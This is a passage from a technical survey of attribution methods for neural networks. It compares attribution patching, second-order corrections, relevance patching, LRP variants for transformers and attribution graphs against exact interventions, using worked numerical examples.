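A direct experiment would vary the two suspected causes independently. It could use a small trained classifier and explain each image for two classes, with four sets of expansion points. A unit's shares are all non-negative if the expansion point only lowers exciting inputs and raises inhibiting ones. They have both signs if it also lowers some inhibiting inputs. Within each type, one can search for points inside and outside the input's region. If the shares' signs are the cause, the maps should behave as follows:

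| Shares | Points in the input's region | Points in another region |
|---|---|---|
| all non-negative | similar for both classes | similar for both classes |
| both signs | different | different |

If region mismatch is the cause, the maps should instead differ between classes in the left column and be similar in the right column, regardless of the signs.

The experiment would have to use the slopes of the true relevance at each expansion point. With the usual relevance model, the slopes are the same wherever the unit is active, so a mismatch could not affect the result. Recalculating the relevance at every point takes too long for VGG-16 but is feasible for a network with a few dozen units.

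A less demanding version could use the training method of Lee and colleagues, which enlarges the linear regions around the training images. If the z⁺-rule's maps stayed just as insensitive to the class in those networks, mismatch would be an unlikely cause. The training also changes the weights, so one would need to run LRP-0 on the same networks to check that the classes still depend on different pixels.

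Comparing classes would miss the kind of error that a mismatch is more likely to cause, as in the earlier three-input example, where DTD gave equal relevance to two inputs that affect the output differently. To detect such errors, the experiment should also compare each unit's relevances with integrated gradients of its true relevance, calculated between the same expansion point and input.

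## First-order estimates in language models, checked against interventions

Researchers studying language models often want to know how much the output would change if one internal activation had a different value. They can measure this by replacing the activation and running the rest of the model. The residual is the difference between the measured change and a first-order estimate of it. Heatmap tests on image models cannot measure the residual, because no one knows the true relevance of a pixel.

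### Activation patching and attribution patching

The direct measurement, activation patching, uses two prompts. In one pair from *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), the first prompt is "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", which a model should continue with "Jessica". In the second prompt, Ashley gives the drink. The experimenter runs the first prompt, overwrites one component's activation with its value from the second, and records the change in a score such as the log-probability of "Jessica". The component may be a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer.

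Let n be the component's activation on the first prompt, n′ its activation on the second, and M the score as a function of that activation. The true effect is

Δ = M(n′) − M(n),

and attribution patching estimates it as

Δ̂ = ∇M(n)·(n′ − n).

This is a first-order Taylor expansion around n. Both ends of the segment come from real prompts, so there is no root to find or choose.

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate Δ̂ for every component at once, whereas activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a 1,024-token prompt.

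### Curvature in place of region changes

Most transformers are not piecewise linear. Their layers use smooth relatives of the ReLU, such as GELU, which multiplies z by the probability Φ(z) that a standard normal variable is below z. Attention weights come from a softmax, and normalisation layers divide their input by a measure of its size. The gradient therefore changes gradually instead of jumping at boundaries. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the residual as

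Δ − Δ̂ = ½·δᵀHδ + higher-order terms,

where δ = n′ − n and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M at n. In a ReLU network, H is zero wherever it exists and the whole residual comes from the kinks.

A sharp enough curve behaves much like a kink. If an attention head divides its weight between two tokens, the weight on the first is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the difference between their scores. This curve is almost flat at both ends, so the ends act like two linear regions. Suppose a patch changes s from 6 to −6. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002, a change of −0.995, but the first-order estimate, which uses the slope at s = 6, is only −0.03. Adding the second-order term gives −0.21, which is still far off.

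### Components the estimate misses

Kramár and colleagues studied attribution patching in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Their tasks included identifying who receives an object, recalling a city's country, and choosing between "a" and "an". They ranked components by their estimated effects, then checked them with activation patching, starting from the top. This method found the most important components with less computation than the alternatives they tried. It worked only somewhat less well on two unrelated passages of text.

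Ranking a component too high does little harm because the check reveals the error, but a component ranked too low may never be checked. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of these mistakenly low rankings.

The first is saturated attention, as in the example above. They fix it by calculating the new attention weights exactly and starting the linear approximation after the softmax.

The second source of error is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the estimate of the indirect part is 10% too large, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. To break up such cancellations, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Three neurons whose effects were missed until this change had ratios of direct to total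 effect of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The first two ratios are consistent with cancellation between direct and indirect effects. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among its indirect effects.

These results concern ranks. Kramár and colleagues say explicitly that they present no evidence on how closely the estimated magnitudes match the true ones.

### Measured errors and a second-order correction

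Zhang and Wang measured the error of attribution patching's estimates in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For each of 14 combinations of model and task, they averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects and divided it by the range of the true effects. The results were between 7.4% and 68.7%.

They then added the term ½·δᵀHδ, which takes one more backward pass and does not require computing the whole Hessian. For large patches, they split the segment from n to n′ into K steps and corrected each one, which reduces their bound on the error by a factor of K². The table shows five of the combinations:

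| Model and task | Attribution patching | One corrected step | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, comparing numbers | 7.4% | 0.6% | – | – |
| GPT-2, who receives the object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, who receives the object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – |
| Pythia-410M, recalling facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

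In Zhang and Wang's full table, one corrected step reduces the error on attention heads by 4% to 92% in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task, and only one of these reductions is above 62%. The table doesn't support their statement that the step reduces the error by 72–90%. In the 14th combination, Pythia-410M on the task of identifying who receives the object, the error more than doubles because the patch is too large for a single second-order step.

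Some of the remaining error is probably not a Taylor residual. Integrated gradients from n to n′ add up to the true effect, apart from sampling error, so more steps should reduce the error. But for Pythia-410M on the task of predicting who receives the object, the error rose from 17.3% with 10 steps to 18.8% with about 40. On the factual tasks, integrated gradients and the five-step correction have almost the same large errors, as if both had converged to a value other than the measured effect. One possible cause is a mismatch between the patched activation and the one used for the gradient.

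Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term to flag estimates that may be wrong. They divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate and flag a component if the ratio is above 0.3. In Pythia-410M, this flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. In GPT-2, it flagged an attention head that ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved that head up to 12th.

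The curvature of a neuron's own activation function had a correlation of only 0.04 with the curvature of the whole network, and using it to correct first-order estimates produced errors above 750%. DTD's root formula, which also considers one unit alone, has a similar weakness.

The second-order method does not transfer to ReLU networks because H is zero there. The correction adds nothing, and the warning ratio is 0 for every component, however many kinks lie between n and n′. Zhang and Wang also mention Guided-AP, which learns the systematic errors from a few exact measurements. It does not depend on the Hessian, so it might work for ReLU networks.

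### Removing tokens from a chain of reasoning

Attribution patching can also estimate which words a model needs. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, use first-order estimates to shorten the reasoning that models write before an answer. Their first score estimates how much the log-probability of the correct answer would fall if one token's residual stream (the running sum to which every layer adds its output) were set to zero at a given layer. This is gradient×input for a hidden activation h. A second score estimates the gain from copying that activation into a run without reasoning.

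Unlike most papers on such scores, theirs writes out the remainder. For the first score, it is at most

½·β·‖h‖²,

where β is the greatest curvature between h and zero. The formula requires continuous second derivatives, which Zhao and colleagues call a working assumption. They don't calculate β, and normalisation can make it enormous. Take the simple normalisation

x/√(x² + 0.000001),

where the small constant prevents division by zero. Reducing x from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 1, but the first-order estimate is about 0.000001, because the output hardly changes until x is close to zero. The bound on the error is about 430,000. Real transformers are less extreme, since the residual stream also carries each activation past the normalisation layers.

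Zhao and colleagues therefore checked the estimates directly on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using eight chains of reasoning about school math problems. They shrank activations by varying amounts and compared the true and estimated drops. The median ratio was within about 10% of the correct value. This result covers only the quarter of activations with the largest effects, and the median can be close to correct even when many individual estimates are far too high or too low.

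They also compared which tokens the estimated and exact rankings selected. When they kept the top 30% of tokens by the first score, the two rankings agreed on 72% of the kept tokens, and when they kept the top 50%, the rankings agreed on 81%. Chance would give 30% and 50%, so agreement was about three fifths of the way from chance to perfect. For the second score, it was slightly more than halfway.

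### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the difference n′ − n but replace the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. For each kind of component, the LRP rule treats part of the calculation as a constant or rescales the gradient:

| Component | What the rule does | When the component's change is exact |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | holds the denominator fixed | the patch leaves the denominator unchanged |
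| GELU and similar functions | holds the factor that multiplies z fixed | the patch sets z to 0 |
| Attention | holds the attention weights fixed | the patch does not change where the head attends |
| Product of two signals | halves the gradient | the patch sets both signals to 0 |

These rules can be much more accurate than the gradient when a patch is large. Suppose a layer divides (x₁, x₂) by its length and the score is the first coordinate of the result. A patch from (1, 0) to (0, 1) lowers the score from 1 to 0. The gradient at (1, 0) is zero, because stretching the vector has no effect and a small sideways step hardly changes the first coordinate, so attribution patching estimates no change. With the denominator fixed at 1, the estimate is −1, which is correct. According to Kramár and colleagues, Nanda, who described attribution patching in 2022, observed that patches to large components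 often involve two activations with similar lengths but different directions, as in this example.

The rules can also be less accurate than the gradient. For GELU at z = 1, the gradient is 1.083, but the rule uses Φ(1) = 0.841, the slope of the line from the origin. For a patch from 1 to 0, the rule gives the exact change of −0.841 and the gradient gives −1.083. But for a patch from 1 to 1.1, the true change is 0.109, and the gradient's estimate of 0.108 is closer than the rule's 0.084.

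Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma families on 100 pairs of prompts about who receives an object. They calculated the correlation between the estimates and the true effects of activation patching. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 with attribution patching and 0.956 with relevance patching. Relevance patching also raised the correlation by a large amount for the residual stream, but by less for attention outputs.

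A correlation does not measure the residual, since it would still be 1 if every estimate were exactly half the true effect. The attention rule wrongly assigns a coefficient of zero to any component that matters only because it changes where a later head attends. The test was unlikely to expose this problem fully because it covered attention outputs but not separate queries and keys, which determine where a head attends.

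In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for the parts of Pythia-70M that match verbs to their subjects. They used features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features. They kept the highest-scoring features and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Relevance patching did about as well as ten-step integrated gradients, with less computation.

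### LRP for attention and normalisation

Relevance patching uses rules from earlier work on explaining a transformer's output in terms of its input tokens. Rescaling the input to a normalisation layer does not change the layer's output, so the gradient multiplied by the input is zero, and gradient×input can lose all the relevance there. Holding the layer's denominator fixed avoids this.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and other researchers introduced in 2024, does not hold the attention weights fixed. It passes relevance back through the softmax to the scores, and from there to the queries and keys. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, give its rules. If score xᵢ produces the weight sᵢ, and that weight has relevance Rᵢ, the score receives

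xᵢ·(Rᵢ − sᵢ·Σⱼ Rⱼ).

(The printed formula has an extra sum over i.) This is gradient×input for the softmax, with each ratio Rⱼ/sⱼ held fixed like the factor in DTD's relevance model.

The relevance each score receives depends on an arbitrary zero point. If two scores are 2 and 0, and the first attention weight has all the relevance, 1, then the scores receive 0.24 and 0. Adding the same vector to every key can raise both scores by 10 without changing the attention weights or the model's output, but the scores then receive 1.43 and −1.19. The sum is 0.24 in both cases, so most of the relevance is not assigned to either score.

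AttnLRP divides relevance equally between attention weights and the values they multiply. Gradient×input would give each the full amount, counting the product twice.

Lee and Millan Arias's own system, DynamicLRP, has rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, so it needs no special code for each new architecture. Some of its rules depart from Taylor's theorem even where an expansion would be exact. For the sum 3 + (−2) = 1 with relevance 1, an expansion around zero gives relevances of 3 and −2. DynamicLRP divides the relevance in proportion to absolute size, which gives 0.6 and 0.4. Both pairs add up to 1, but the second doesn't show that −2 lowers the sum.

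Lee and Millan Arias support their claim that the scores are faithful to the model with results at least as good as those of specialised LRP programs. In a test that perturbs pixels in order of relevance, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 on the image network VGG, compared with 1.69 for a specialised program. On reading-comprehension questions, its top-ranked token was correct for 93.70% of answers from the language model RoBERTa-large and 95.06% from Flan-T5-large.

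Such tests show whether a method ranks important inputs highly, which is often what users want. They depend only on the order of the scores, so they provide little information about the residual. If removing three tokens separately would lower the output by 10, 5 and 1, relevances of 3, 2 and 1 would rank them perfectly, even though the first is too small by 7. A method can therefore do well on these tests even if its expansion is invalid or it uses no expansion.

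### Attribution graphs

The attribution graph, which Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), is the case closest to a ReLU network. They replace the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, a trained substitute built from sparse features. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their actual values for a given prompt. They then add constants, called error nodes, to make up the difference between the substitute's output and the original's.

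The only non-linearity left is in the features. Each feature computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it exceeds a threshold, or 0 otherwise. As long as the same features stay active, every feature's value is a linear function of the earlier ones, so the graph can give exact direct effects. An earlier paper, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), used sparse modules in GPT-2 Small, also to avoid approximating the effect of each component.

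The set of active features plays the role of an activation pattern. Suppose feature A has the value 2, and feature B has the sum 0.5·A + 0.4 and a threshold of 1. B is then 1.4. If it adds three times its value to the score of some output word, changing A has these effects:

| A | B's sum | B | Change in the word's score | Change according to the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
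| 1.5 | 1.15 | 1.15 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −4.2 | −3 |

The graph is exact until A falls to 1.2, where B switches off, dropping from 1 to 0 at once. Even a tiny change in A can cause this error, so it can be worse than a region mismatch in a ReLU network, where each ReLU has a kink at its boundary but no jump.

According to the page for *circuit-tracer*, a program that builds these graphs, the attribution step covers only features with non-zero values. So the graph would contain no link between A and a third feature that A was keeping below its threshold, even though removing A could activate that feature.

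With *circuit-tracer*, users can check these estimates by setting features to any value and observing how the model's output changes. If suppressing a feature has the effect that the graph implies, this supports the proposed mechanism. A change in the right direction is weaker evidence than a change of the right size, and users need the size to measure the residual.

An intervention can give an unexpected result because the transcoder works differently from the MLP layers it replaces, because the attention weights or denominators changed, or because some features crossed their thresholds. Repeating the intervention in stages could separate these causes. The first run would keep the transcoder and hold the attention weights, denominators and set of active features fixed, and it should match the graph exactly. The second would let features switch on and off, so any new discrepancy would be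 the equivalent of a region mismatch. Later runs could unfreeze the attention weights and denominators, and finally restore the original MLP layers.

Freezing attention also means that the graph shows what information a head moves but not why the head attends to a particular token. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns in terms of interactions between features and adds the results to the graphs. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so it depends on pairs of features, and a first-order expansion that changes both at once is not exact even before the softmax. If a query and a key both fall from 2 to 0, their product falls by 4, but the first-order estimate is a fall of 8.
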